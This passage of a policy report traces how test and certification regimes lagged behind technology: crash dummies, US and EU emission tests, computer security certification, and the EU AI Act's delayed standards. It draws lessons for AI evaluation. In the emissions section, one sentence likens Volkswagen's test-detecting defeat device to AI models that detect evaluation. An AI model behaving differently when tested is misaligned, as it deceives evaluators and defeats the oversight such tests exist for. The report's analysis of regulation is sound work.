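| NHTSA adds the interlock option | 1972 | Aug 1975 |
| Sixth Circuit rejects the dummy | 1972 | After a new specification |
| NHTSA specifies the Hybrid II | 1973 | No enforceable date |
| Congress bans interlocks | 1974 | No enforceable date |
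| Coleman suspends the requirement | 1976 | None |
| Adams restores it | 1977 | Model years 1982–84 |
| NHTSA rescinds it | 1981 | None |
| Supreme Court overturns the rescission | 1983 | NHTSA must reconsider |
| Department issues a new rule | 1984 | Phase-in from Sept 1986 |
| Congress requires airbags | 1991 | Sept 1997, cars |

### How much delay the dummy caused

When the court ruled in December 1972, car makers had two years and eight months left before the August 1975 deadline. If NHTSA had given them the same amount of time from August 1973, when it specified the new dummy, the requirement would have taken effect in April 1976, eight months late. The phase-in actually began in September 1986, 11 years after the original deadline, so by this estimate the dummy accounts for about 6% of the delay. Airbags became compulsory in all new cars another 11 years later.

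The dummy may have done more damage indirectly. The court struck it out, which left the interlock as the only option still in force from August 1973. Wright observed that Coleman's fear of a public backlash came largely from the interlock, so a better dummy in 1970 might have prevented some of the political trouble. But Ford and other makers had asked for the interlock option to avoid fitting passive restraints so soon, and most would probably have chosen it anyway.

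Some of the remaining delay was ordinary engineering, since makers needed time to build up production and airbags were harder to fit in small cars. But successive administrations kept cancelling the deadline, and each new rule brought a new preparation period. Most of the wait after 1973 was political, and a better test could not have prevented it.

### Which legal duties the ruling affects

*Chrysler* is a narrow precedent. The court interpreted the word "objective" in one statute, and its reading binds only the federal courts in its own region. Congress could write an AI law without that word. The ruling matters most for an agency that sets a pass mark under a statute with a similar requirement and punishes companies whose products fail. Such an agency would need a test that gives nearly the same result whether the company or the government runs it. The three teams' reading-comprehension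 scores in the 2024 AI pilot were too far apart to meet that standard.

The ruling leaves Congress free to impose duties with no pass mark. A disclosure duty could require a developer to publish its evaluation results and explain how it got them. An access duty could require it to let government evaluators examine the model, and a process duty could require it to run the best available tests, keep records and respond to warning signs in writing. A company can do all of this with an imperfect test, because compliance doesn't depend on the score. The Ford case supports this distinction, since the court let the interlock duty stand once inspectors could check it without the dummy.

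Such duties can still face other legal limits. An agency that imposes them by regulation must give adequate reasons, as *State Farm* requires. A process duty must also say clearly enough what counts as a proper test or response. The car makers had argued that Standard 208 was unconstitutionally vague, but Peck didn't decide that question. If a regulator penalises companies for bad scores, it has brought back a pass mark and will need a test reliable enough to support one.

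## Vehicle emissions: a forced technology and an outdated test

A month after NHTSA made automatic crash protection compulsory, Congress ordered the same car makers to cut exhaust pollution by about 90%. The makers again protested that they lacked the technology, but most new cars had catalytic converters by the 1975 model year. Regulators already had an exhaust test, so nobody had to develop one alongside the converter. European regulators also had a working test, but they kept it so long that by 2016 new cars used 42% more fuel on the road than their official figures indicated.

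### The 90% cut

A technology-forcing rule sets a standard that existing technology cannot yet meet. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2016) calls the Clean Air Act of 1970 probably the most famous American example. The Act required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburnt fuel) by the 1975 model year, and 90% less nitrogen oxides (NOx) by 1976. Carmakers could use any technology to meet these limits. Senator Edmund Muskie, the Act's chief sponsor, accepted that industries would "be asked to do what seems to be impossible at the present time" (National Research Council, *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions*, 2006).

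Congress had reason to doubt the carmakers' claims about what was possible. In 1957 the industry's own researchers had identified the catalytic converter as the most promising approach to controlling emissions. A converter passes exhaust over metals such as platinum, which turn pollutants into harmless gases. In March 1964 the carmakers told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 model year. In June the state certified four devices as practical, three of them converters from outside suppliers, which allowed it to make controls compulsory within about a year. By August the carmakers had found that they could fit their own devices for the 1966 model year. Dexter (1979) describes these events in detail in *Case Study of the Innovation Process*. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay emission controls.

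EPA published the new hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits and the procedure for measuring them on the same day, 23 June 1971, less than six months after the Act. In the test, a driver takes the car through a set pattern of speeds on rollers while equipment samples the exhaust. The government had been testing new cars since the 1968 models, so this procedure revised an existing test. According to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Federal Exhaust Emission Certification Standards*, the hydrocarbon limit rose from 2.2 to 3.4 grams per mile in 1972, but the new procedure was so much more demanding that the higher limit was stricter.

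The procedure was weakest on durability. Cars had to stay within the limits for 50,000 miles, and by spring 1972 nobody had driven a car with a complete 1975 control system that far.

### A one-year escape hatch

The Act let EPA suspend the 1975 limits once, for one year, if makers had tried in good faith and the technology was not available. Five companies applied in spring 1972, and EPA turned them all down in May. It had data on 500 test cars, of which only one had met both limits. EPA argued that the makers could nevertheless comply in time, using this formula:

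```
emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor
```

A factor above 1 means that a car's emissions rise with age. The National Academy of Sciences used 2.5. For Ford's hydrocarbon emissions, EPA used 0.80, which implies that the cars would get cleaner as they aged, and it never explained why. A car that emits 0.30 grams per mile at 4,000 miles (an invented figure) would end up at 0.24 with EPA's factor, which is under the limit of 0.41, and at 0.75 with the Academy's, which is well over it.

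In February 1973, Judge Leventhal sent the decision back to EPA in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*. He agreed that the agency could rely on a prediction, but it had to show that its method was reliable. He also compared the harm each possible mistake could do. An unnecessary suspension would do little harm to the air, because the 1974 cars already emitted 80% less hydrocarbon and 69% less carbon monoxide than uncontrolled cars. Wrongly refusing one could in theory shut down the industry, though he thought it much more likely that the government would relax the limits at the last minute.

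That relaxation would have hurt the company that had tried hardest to meet the limits. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors, and the controls of the time made cars more expensive and less pleasant to drive. If the government loosened the limits after Ford had tooled up to meet them, Ford would be selling worse cars than its rivals for no reason. A carmaker that expects a deadline to be postponed therefore has a reason to delay its own work, which makes postponement more likely. Leventhal thought a single, limited suspension would make the final deadline easier to enforce, and he treated the 1976 deadline as absolute.

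In April 1973 EPA granted the suspension and set interim limits. According to the *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (U.S. Senate Committee on Public Works, 1973), EPA feared shortages and defects if every maker introduced converters on every model at once. It therefore set limits that would require converters on all new passenger cars in California, about a tenth of the national market. The national limits were looser, and EPA expected makers to meet them on most models without converters.

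More postponements followed. In 1974 Congress moved the dates but kept the final limits, as Pedersen (1974) notes. In 1975 EPA granted another year because of a fear that converters would give off dangerous sulphates, which proved unfounded. That June the White House asked Congress to hold the existing limits until 1981, according to the White House's *Press Conference of Frank Zarb* (1975). Congress set new dates in 1977 and weakened the NOx limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile. The original NOx figure came back only with the 1994 models. These are the delays by model year, using the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' dates:

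| Pollutant | Original limit (grams per mile) | First due | In force | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 | 5 years |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981 | 6 years |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 1994 | 18 years |

The converters arrived much sooner than the limits. No new cars had them in 1974, and more than 80% did in 1975. These early converters didn't remove NOx. The three-way converter removes all three pollutants, but only if a sensor and a computer keep the air-fuel mixture almost exactly right. A General Motors vice president called it "a theoretical possibility" in early 1975. In June 1976 California's regulators announced that four Volvos with the system had averaged 0.20 grams of hydrocarbons, 2.8 of carbon monoxide and 0.17 of NOx per mile, allowing for 50,000 miles of wear. These averages were below all three original limits, which American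 carmakers were telling Congress nobody could meet.

Ford's head of car engineering dismissed the announcement as "half a press release". Critics fairly pointed out that the Volvo engine had only four cylinders and that its sensor needed replacing every 15,000 miles. But they were arguing about a measurement that had a standard method, which carmakers and regulators lacked in their 1972 dispute over the crash dummy.

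### How European cars outgrew their test

Europe's laboratory test, the New European Driving Cycle, took about 20 minutes and covered 11 kilometres on rollers. The driving was gentle, with long stretches at constant speed, and in one part the driver took 26 seconds to reach 50 kilometres an hour. Because the speeds were fixed, any laboratory could repeat the test, but engineers also knew in advance every speed at which the regulator would measure the car. They could tune the engine and its pollution controls to do well at those speeds, regardless of how the car performed at others. The campaign group Transport & Environment published a report on this practice, *Cycle Beating and the EU Test Cycle for Cars*, in 1998.

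Unlike the crash dummy, which had been unreliable, this test remained reliable, in the OECD's sense, as it lost its relevance. The best record of that loss comes from the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group that compares official carbon dioxide (CO2) and fuel figures with those from real driving. Wheels Within Wales' *Mileage gap widens between test and true figures*, a report on the ICCT's 2017 edition, gives the figures for 2001 and 2016, and the ICCT's *From laboratory to road* gives the figure for 2017. The last two figures come from the ICCT's *The gap between real-world and official values for CO2 emissions* and cover cars with combustion engines under the laboratory test that replaced the old cycle in 2017.

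| Year | Laboratory test | Road figures above official figures by |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Old | 9% |
| 2016 | Old | 42% |
| 2017 | Old | 39% |
| 2018 | New | 8% |
| 2022 | New | 14% |

Between 2001 and 2017, the average official CO2 figure for new cars fell by 30%, from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre. Emissions on the road were 9% above the official figure in 2001 and 39% above it in 2017, so they fell from about 185 grams (170 × 1.09) to 165 (119 × 1.39). That is a fall of about 20 grams, or 11%, compared with 51 grams in the official figures.

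The problem was worse for NOx from diesel cars, because some makers had gone beyond tuning. In September 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had been using a defeat device, software that detects the laboratory test, much as some AI models can detect when they are being evaluated. The car ran its NOx controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road. Makers had an incentive to do this because running the controls fully can increase fuel use or reduce performance or durability. A stricter laboratory cycle would not have solved the problem, since software can be written to detect any fixed sequence of speeds.

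### Nineteen years to a road test

The replacement test for NOx takes place on public roads. A technician attaches portable measuring equipment to the car and drives it in ordinary traffic, so engineers cannot know the exact driving conditions in advance or program them into the car's software. The EU's Joint Research Centre first investigated the idea in 2007. The Commission set up a working group in January 2011, according to *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/646* (2016). According to AECC's *Real Driving Emissions*, the test procedure was adopted in May 2015, four months before the Volkswagen scandal, and the limits in October 2015, a month after it. The scandal therefore did not start the reform, though it may have made the reform harder to weaken.

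From January 2016 carmakers had to run the test on new diesel models for monitoring only, with no pass mark. Binding limits began in September 2017, with a tolerance that the law calls a conformity factor. The laboratory limit for diesel NOx was 80 milligrams per kilometre, so a factor of 2.1 allowed a car to emit up to 168 milligrams per kilometre on the road.

| New models from | All new cars from | Factor | NOx allowed on the road (mg/km) |
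|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2017 | Sept 2019 | 2.1 | 168 |
| Jan 2020 | Jan 2021 | 1.43 | 114 |
| Sept 2023 | Sept 2024 | 1.10 | 88 |

Part of the tolerance covered errors in the portable equipment, which is less accurate than a laboratory. Automotive IQ's *Real Driving Emissions* explains that this allowance was originally 0.5. The other 0.6 in the first factor gave the makers extra time, and the ICCT (2016) reported that the factor would fall to 1.5 in 2020. The allowance for error could also shrink as the equipment improved. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Clean Mobility* describes a review of more than 550 tests, after which the Joint Research Centre concluded that the allowance could be cut from 0.43 to 0.23.

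This arrangement let the EU start enforcing a test that was still imprecise, but it also set a weaker limit than the underlying law, and Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged it in court. In December 2018 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had no power to loosen a limit set by legislators. The EU's highest court overturned that judgment in 2022 because the cities had no right to sue, so the tolerances survived. In the meantime, the European Parliament had pressed for the tolerances to end by 30 September 2022 (Council of the European Union, 2020).

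The first binding limit took effect about 19 years after the 1998 report, or 21 if we count until the limit covered all new cars. The first nine years passed before the Joint Research Centre investigated a road test. Developing the procedure took another eight, and the last two were rule lag, during which carmakers prepared. The starting point is debatable, because the 1998 report was an early warning and the ICCT worked out its figure for 2001 only later. Even counting from 2007, the process took ten years.

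The road test seems to have worked. DieselNet's *EU* credits it with forcing makers to fit more robust NOx controls. The new laboratory test, which still determines official CO2 figures, has dated quickly. For conventional cars, the gap between official and real-world emissions grew by about 1.5 percentage points a year between 2018 and 2022, compared with 2.2 a year under the old cycle between 2001 and 2016. The gap is much larger for plug-in hybrids because their official figures assume that owners charge them often. On average they emit five times their official CO2 value, according to newmobility.news' *ICCT PHEVs emit 5 times more CO2 in real world conditions* (2026). The EU can now track the gap because new cars have had to record their fuel use since 2021. The European Environment Agency explains that the Commission must use the data to check that the laboratory test still represents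 real driving.

### Do deadlines speed up innovation?

The American history supports a modest version of this claim. Carmakers had known about catalytic converters since the 1950s and fitted none to production cars until Congress set a deadline. But the deadline mostly forced them to mass-produce something that already worked on a small scale. The National Research Council's definition of technology forcing covers technologies that experiments or pilot projects have already shown to be feasible. The three-way converter is better evidence of invention under pressure, although outside suppliers and two Swedish carmakers worried about their American sales did much of the development.

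The legal limits were only part of the reason most 1975 cars had converters. General Motors fitted them to its whole range, including small cars that could have passed without them, because they let it tune its engines to use less fuel. It had also spent a great deal developing them, which it probably wouldn't have done without the 1970 deadline.

Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, counted American patents from 1968 to 1998 and found 2,108 for emission control and 6,357 for car safety. Both rose in the 1970s, fell in the 1980s, when regulators eased off, and rose again in the 1990s. This fits the idea that regulation drives invention, though a count is a rough guide because patents vary so much in value. More patents also didn't mean faster adoption, since airbags took much longer than converters to reach most cars. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments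 in technology forcing*, put more weight on how regulators carry out a rule. In earlier work they noted that EPA needed Congress to approve long delays, whereas NHTSA could postpone its own deadlines, so car makers had more to gain from fighting NHTSA.

Carmakers in Europe also had to meet CO2 targets, and they did so largely by improving laboratory results rather than emissions on the road. A deadline speeds up progress on whatever the regulator measures, and if the test is poor, much of that effort can go into raising scores without improving real performance. The EU had no comparable deadline for replacing the test. A deadline might not have shortened the eight years of development by much, given that EPA missed its dates for validating hormone tests, but it could have shortened the nine years before development began.

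## Computer security certification and short product cycles

Europe's emissions test for cars took many years to become outdated, but a software security evaluation can be outdated before it is finished. Companies release new versions every few months, and any change may affect security. The US government has had this problem since the 1980s, first with the Orange Book, then with the Common Criteria and with FIPS 140, its standard for encryption products. Government buyers have often had to choose between a certified old version and a newer, uncertified one.

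### The Orange Book

By the late 1960s several people could use one computer at the same time, and the US Air Force wanted to keep secret files on machines that people without security clearance also used. A Defense Department task force concluded that no existing system could do this safely. The department first paid contractors to build secure systems, but in the late 1970s it decided to evaluate commercial products against published criteria instead. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) is the fullest account. Lipner reviewed the criteria before publication and later created Microsoft's process for writing secure software, so he knew the scheme well but had a rival approach.

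Grace Nibaldi, of the research organisation MITRE, outlined criteria for evaluating computer security in 1979. The Defense Department opened an evaluation centre inside the National Security Agency in 1981 and published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book, in August 1983. The first products completed evaluation in 1984, a test lag of about five years from Nibaldi's outline.

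The Orange Book's seven classes, from least to most secure, were D, C1, C2, B1, B2, B3 and A1. In a C2 system, users can control who opens their files, the system records what people do, and a new file can't contain leftover data from a deleted one. A B1 system also labels files by secrecy and stops programs from copying secret information into files that people with lower clearance can read.

Companies and evaluators soon found that they read the criteria differently. A 1982 draft had named IBM's access-control product RACF as an example of C2, but RACF received only C1 in 1984. People involved at the time attributed this to the rule on leftover data, which IBM's engineers thought would slow the system too much. Lipner concedes that IBM should have expected this. Other requirements were less clear. Class C2 required access controls on "named objects", for example, and companies disagreed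 with evaluators about whether these included the channels programs use to exchange messages.

Evaluators and companies discussed such questions in an online forum, which received more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000. In a 1988 entry, "security relevant" meant anything that "the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Judge Peck rejected the crash dummy because its readings weren't objective, and would probably have rejected this definition for the same reason.

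### C2 by '92

The evaluation centre had expected companies to reach C2 quickly and then move up to higher classes. But by 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had reached B2 or above. Few customers wanted the stricter controls, and a secure email system built on them had proved almost unusable in a naval experiment.

The centre turned its attention to C2. In 1987 a government committee issued a policy requiring agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, and the slogan "C2 by '92" gave the deadline. The rule lag was therefore about five years. These are the evaluations completed in all classes, from Lipner's yearly totals:

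| Period | Evaluations completed | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1984–1987 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 1988–1992 | 20 | 4 |
| 1993–1995 | 33 | 11 |
| 1996–1998 | 13 | 4.3 |

By the end of 1992 the centre had completed 30 evaluations, including repeat evaluations of some products. Its busiest year was 1994, with 17 evaluations. Lipner still thinks the policy worked, because most large companies eventually had their standard operating systems evaluated at C2, and agencies could hardly buy one without the rating. It helped that C2 required much less than the centre had originally wanted, and many companies could meet it by adding controls to products they already sold.

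A rating could still arrive very late in a product's life. Microsoft's *Windows NT C2 Evaluations* (1999) dates the government's announcement of the C2 rating for Windows NT 4.0 to 2 December 1999. Microsoft had released NT 4.0 in 1996, and its successor, Windows 2000, went on sale 11 weeks after the announcement. Many organisations kept using NT 4.0 for years, so the rating had some value, but anyone who wanted the latest version had to use it without a rating.

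In 1989 the centre set out a programme for this problem, the Ratings Maintenance Phase. Companies trained their own staff to analyse how each change affected security, and the centre reviewed their report instead of evaluating the whole product again. This saved a lot of time on small changes, but a major redesign still needed a new evaluation. The programme at first covered only classes up to B1, and it relied on companies to notice when their own changes had weakened security.

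### The Common Criteria

European governments had their own criteria, so companies that sold on both sides of the Atlantic had to pay for two evaluations. In 1999 the Common Criteria replaced both schemes. Under the new system, a company states what security its product provides, and an accredited laboratory checks those claims. A government body then reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. The certificate confirms only that the product does what the company claimed, which may be less than the buyer needs.

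From July 2002 the US government required agencies to buy evaluated security products for national security systems. It let agencies defer compliance, case by case, when the evaluated products lacked the latest technology or did not meet the agencies' needs. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the results in *Information Assurance* (2006).

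The number of products with American certificates had grown from about 20 in January 2002 to 127 in February 2006. Another 142 were in evaluation, and five to seven more entered it each month. The programme had lost about ten of the reviewers who checked the laboratories' work, and new ones took 12 to 24 months to train. GAO warned that a backlog could develop.

Companies took about six months on average to write the documents required before testing could begin. The time and cost after that depended on the type of product and how thoroughly the laboratory had to examine it. Companies also raised their costs by including features that agencies didn't need. They tended to underestimate how long evaluation would take, partly because laboratories counted from signing the contract to the end of testing, while companies counted from deciding to seek a certificate to receiving it. Legislators who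 set a deadline need the companies' figure, because the laboratories' figure leaves out the preparation and the final government review.

Like the Orange Book scheme, the programme had a shortcut for new versions. A company could ask for a review of the changes alone if it submitted a plan for maintaining the product and a report on what it would maintain. The shortcut didn't solve the problem, and ten of the 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products told GAO that the versions on the approved list were not the most current.

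### Waiting for a FIPS 140 certificate

FIPS 140 is a Federal Information Processing Standard for cryptographic modules, the software or hardware that encrypts data and handles the keys. An accredited laboratory tests each module, and a joint programme of NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security reviews the laboratory's report. US federal agencies that need to encrypt data must use a certified module. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* treats data encrypted by an uncertified module as unencrypted.

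NIST has spent seven years replacing version 140-2 of the standard with version 140-3. According to NIST, the new version makes few major technical changes, but it relies on international standards, which meant changing the procedures for testing and review.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Sept 2019 | FIPS 140-3 takes effect |
| Sept 2020 | NIST starts accepting modules for 140-3 |
| Sept 2021 | NIST stops accepting most new modules for 140-2 |
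| June 2024 | NIST starts issuing interim 140-3 certificates |
| Sept 2026 | NIST moves the remaining 140-2 certificates to a historical list |

NIST was already reporting a "significant backlog" in September 2020, days before it accepted the first 140-3 submissions. The consultancy Corsec tracked the wait for government review in *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*. The wait for 140-3 rose from 647 days in October 2023 to 728 in May 2024, while the wait for 140-2 stayed at about 13 months. At that pace, a company that submitted a 140-3 module in May 2024 would have waited until May 2026, four months before 140-2 certificates lost their active status.

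NIST responded with interim validation. A company that had submitted its module before 2024 could choose a faster review and receive a certificate for two years instead of five. According to *NIST Announces Availability of FIPS 140-3 Interim Validation Option* (Gervis, 2024), the aim was to shorten the queue and have enough 140-3 modules ready before the 140-2 certificates expired. This seems a reasonable trade-off, since products that get less scrutiny must be reviewed again sooner.

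NIST also began to process submissions automatically if they followed a standard format. It already had a separate programme for testing encryption algorithms, which is comparatively easy to automate because each input has a correct output that software can compare with the module's output. Reviewers still have to judge the rest of the laboratory's report, and they start new reports only when they are free.

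According to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, one Intel module was in the queue for at least 341 days from June 2025. For 250 of those days it was waiting for a reviewer to start, a delay that faster testing would not have shortened.

The wait seems to have become shorter. In February 2026 the software company CIQ (2026) announced that one of its modules had passed the algorithm tests and joined the queue, and that it expected a certificate in the second quarter of 2027. A module that appears to be the same one received its certificate in November 2026, at least four months earlier than CIQ expected.

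### After the September 2026 deadline

On 21 September 2026, the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates moved to the historical list (Ivezic, 2026, *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*). Agencies may keep using these modules in existing systems but should not put them into new ones. NIST therefore kept its fixed date without forcing agencies to switch off equipment that had no replacement. The EU similarly let companies keep using cosmetic ingredients with old animal data.

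New systems are harder, especially if they need protection against future quantum computers, which could break much of today's encryption. Attackers can store encrypted data now to decrypt later. *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026) examined 854 records of 140-3 modules in December 2026. Only 23 covered either of two main algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. One of these algorithms produces digital signatures, and six of its eight software certificates dated from November.

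Web browsers already use the new methods to agree on encryption keys, but organisations that must use validated modules have had to wait for the certificate, and then for suppliers to build the certified module into products. Hurst warns that if a rule also requires these organisations to adopt the new algorithms by a set date, they can be "stuck with a deadline and no way to meet it". The certification rule was meant to keep weak encryption out of government, but it has also delayed the adoption of stronger encryption there.

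### When the certified version is less secure

OpenSSL is a free software library that many websites use for encryption. Version 3.1.2 of its module has a 140-3 certificate that runs from March 2025 to March 2030. OpenSSL's *CVEs and the FIPS provider* records three flaws in that version that OpenSSL had already fixed in later versions when NIST issued the certificate. Two could make a program spend a long time checking an oversized key. The third might let somebody in the same data centre learn about a secret key by timing the module as it signed data.

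The certificate covers version 3.1.2 but not the versions with the fixes. An agency that uses the certified module must accept the flaws or work around them, for instance by rejecting oversized keys before the module checks them. An agency that installs the corrected module has better encryption, but that encryption doesn't count under the rule.

OpenSSL's next certificate turned out better:

| Date | Event |
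|---|---|
| Apr 2025 | OpenSSL releases version 3.5, with post-quantum algorithms |
| Oct 2025 | OpenSSL and its laboratory submit version 3.5.4 |
| 2026 | OpenSSL fixes one flaw in the module in 3.5.6 and another in 3.5.7 |
| Nov 2026 | NIST issues a certificate, which covers 3.5.9 |
| 17 Nov 2026 | The French government warns of flaws in versions before 3.5.10 |

OpenSSL (2025) announced that it had submitted version 3.5.4 for certification, with only the final government review left. During that review, OpenSSL fixed a flaw that could leak leftover contents of the computer's memory and another that weakened a check on the other party's key. The certificate covered version 3.5.9, which included both fixes. If it had covered 3.5.4, NIST would have approved a version with two known flaws. The process took about 19 months from release to certificate.

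Even so, OpenSSL 3.5.9 was out of date within the month. According to CERT-FR's *Multiples vulnérabilités dans OpenSSL* (2026), an attacker could use the newly discovered flaws to take a system offline. These flaws may well be outside the certified module, as most OpenSSL flaws are. Of the 87 flaws OpenSSL has listed since version 3.0.0, only nine definitely affect a module of this kind. Users can update the rest of the library and keep the certified module, so a narrow certificate goes out of date more slowly than one for the whole product would.

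NIST's *FIPS 140-3 CMVP Management Manual* also distinguishes full submissions from several kinds of smaller update to a module that already has a certificate. When a company fixes a publicly known flaw, for example, it can have the laboratory test only the parts that the fix affects. After NIST stopped accepting new modules under FIPS 140-2, it still accepted updates that left the certificate's expiry date unchanged. Companies could therefore repair an old product but couldn't use a series of small repairs to keep extending its certification.

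These rules reduce the work, but someone still has to do what remains before the corrected version counts as validated. Regulators could let agencies install an urgent fix at once and have the laboratory check it afterwards. A bad fix might then go unnoticed for a few weeks, but an attacker who knows about the original flaw seems the greater danger. Regulators will face a similar choice when a developer modifies an AI model that has already passed its evaluation.

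### What the evaluations caught and missed

The best evidence for certification is that evaluators kept finding faults. Officials of the Common Criteria programme told GAO that nearly every evaluated product had software flaws, and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. One laboratory found documentation faults in all 90 products it had evaluated. Six of the seven companies GAO visited thought evaluation had improved the way they developed products, which could also help products that were never evaluated.

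But the programme had not collected data on the flaws and fixes, so the only source for the average was the officials themselves. The officials said this was because laboratories had signed confidentiality agreements with the companies. Nobody could check whether the fixes mattered much, or whether certified products ended up safer than others. A company could also remove a flawed feature from the evaluation and sell the product with the flaw still in it.

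Lipner's evidence is less favourable. In the late 1990s independent researchers began to publish security flaws in commercial products, and evaluated products withstood attack no better than the rest. In 2014 the American Common Criteria scheme concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost. It replaced them with narrow tests of particular functions. Laboratories can run these tests more consistently, but passing them is weaker evidence that the whole system is secure. Lipner credits the Orange Book with making companies take security more seriously, and the access controls that C2 required are now common. But he thinks companies might have added them anyway, and that the scheme did more harm than good.

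808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) lists serious flaws in modules certified under FIPS 140. The standard itself contributed to one of them. It requires modules to test themselves when they start up, and in one certified model of the YubiKey, a small device for logging in securely, those tests left predictable data where the device needed random numbers. The ordinary consumer model didn't have this flaw. The article still credits FIPS 140 with driving a generation of worthless encryption products off the market, and recommends that buyers insist on a certificate as a minimum.

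## The EU AI Act's high-risk rules and their late standards

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards for complying with them weren't ready. Lawmakers postponed the rules by 16 months for some systems and a year for others, and the postponement took effect six days before the original date. By contrast, in September 2026 NIST kept its deadline for old encryption certificates, although the new ones had been slow to arrive.

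### Broad duties and detailed standards

The Act has two groups of high-risk systems. The first is stand-alone systems used in eight sensitive areas, including hiring, education, policing and border control. The second is AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as some medical devices. This second group originally had until August 2027 to comply. A simple program that ranks job applicants can be high-risk, while frontier models come under separate rules.

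Companies must manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs, allow human oversight, and make their systems accurate, robust and secure enough for their purpose. But the Act doesn't specify how many mistakes a program that ranks job applicants may make, or how to count them. EU product laws usually leave such details to harmonised standards.

The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies, to write a standard. Their joint AI committee writes a draft, and national standards bodies comment and vote on it in a public enquiry. After the committee deals with the comments, the national bodies normally hold a final vote. Once the standard is published, the Commission checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity". The Commission says this puts the burden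 of proof on public authorities if they think the company has not complied.

The standards are voluntary, so companies can comply with the law without them, though it is harder. A missing crash dummy, by contrast, might make a crash-test rule impossible to obey. Adam Leon Smith, who built a website that tracks the AI Act standards, points to the EU's rules for radio equipment. Until the EU harmonised the cybersecurity standards in 2025, he says, nearly all manufacturers had to plan for an expensive outside assessment instead of assessing their products themselves.

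### Three years for the first standard

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the AI standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final. It wanted them by April 2025, which would have given companies 16 months to apply them. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and the next one, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

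| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | CEN and CENELEC set up their AI committee |
| May 2023 | Commission requests standards by April 2025 |
| July 2024 | EU publishes the AI Act |
| June 2025 | Commission moves the due date to August 2025 |
| Oct 2025 | CEN and CENELEC shorten their procedure |
| Jan 2026 | First draft fails in its public enquiry |
| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt that standard, EN 18286 |
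| July 2026 | EU publishes new dates for the high-risk rules |
| Oct 2026 | Commission cites EN 18286 in the Official Journal |

The August 2025 date was unrealistic when the Commission set it, because it was two months away and no draft standard had reached public enquiry. The first draft reached that stage in the autumn.

That draft became EN 18286, which describes a quality management system for organising, documenting and controlling a company's work on an AI system. It failed the enquiry because too few countries supported it and they represented too small a share of the population. The committee received 1,288 comments and scheduled a five-day meeting in London to settle disputes about them, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, dates the adoption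 of EN 18286 to 12 July 2026 and its citation to 14 October. The standard was therefore adopted three years and two months after the Commission's request and gained legal effect three months later.

All the other standards were still in development on 21 October 2026, according to European Parliament Research. *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a July list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, includes drafts on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, data quality, bias, cybersecurity and conformity assessment (the procedure for checking a system against the Act). A method for evaluating computer vision systems was also unfinished.

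The one finished standard covers how a company works, so a company could follow it fully and still have no agreed way to measure whether its system is biased or easy to attack.

### Why the standards were late

At a committee meeting in November 2025, Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Yet about 200 people from 22 European countries had registered for the meeting. Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* describes the committee as the largest and most inclusive that anyone in the standards community has seen. Such a large group is slow to agree, and on the risk management draft alone the committee had to review more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions.

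Agreement was harder because the committee wasn't writing down established practice. Smith points out that the Commission had asked for standards in areas with "no existing state of the art". The committee couldn't simply adopt international standards either. The existing one for managing AI within an organisation, for example, had goals and definitions that didn't match the Act's. The Commission also reviewed a working draft on cybersecurity and found it needed improvements before it could qualify for citation, so the drafting team began rewriting it.

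Some of the questions were political as well as technical. The European Ombudsman, the EU's complaints watchdog, noted in *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* that the two private bodies would have to make discretionary choices about protecting fundamental rights. Engineers can measure how much more often a hiring program rejects women than equally qualified men, but they can't determine from that measurement how large a difference the law should tolerate.

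EN 18286 suggests that missing science only partly explains the delays. It is a management standard, so it needed no new measurement technique, and the committee had an international standard to learn from, but it still took more than three years. Late standards are also common in other industries. Smith mentions a European cement standard whose revision has taken over a decade, and suspects that AI is harder to standardize than cement.

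### Shortcuts and their critics

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC approved "exceptional measures" to have the standards available by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two main changes. A small group of experts already working on the standards would finish the six most delayed drafts. If a draft then did well in its public enquiry, the national bodies could skip the final vote, and the committee would save the enquiry comments for the next version.

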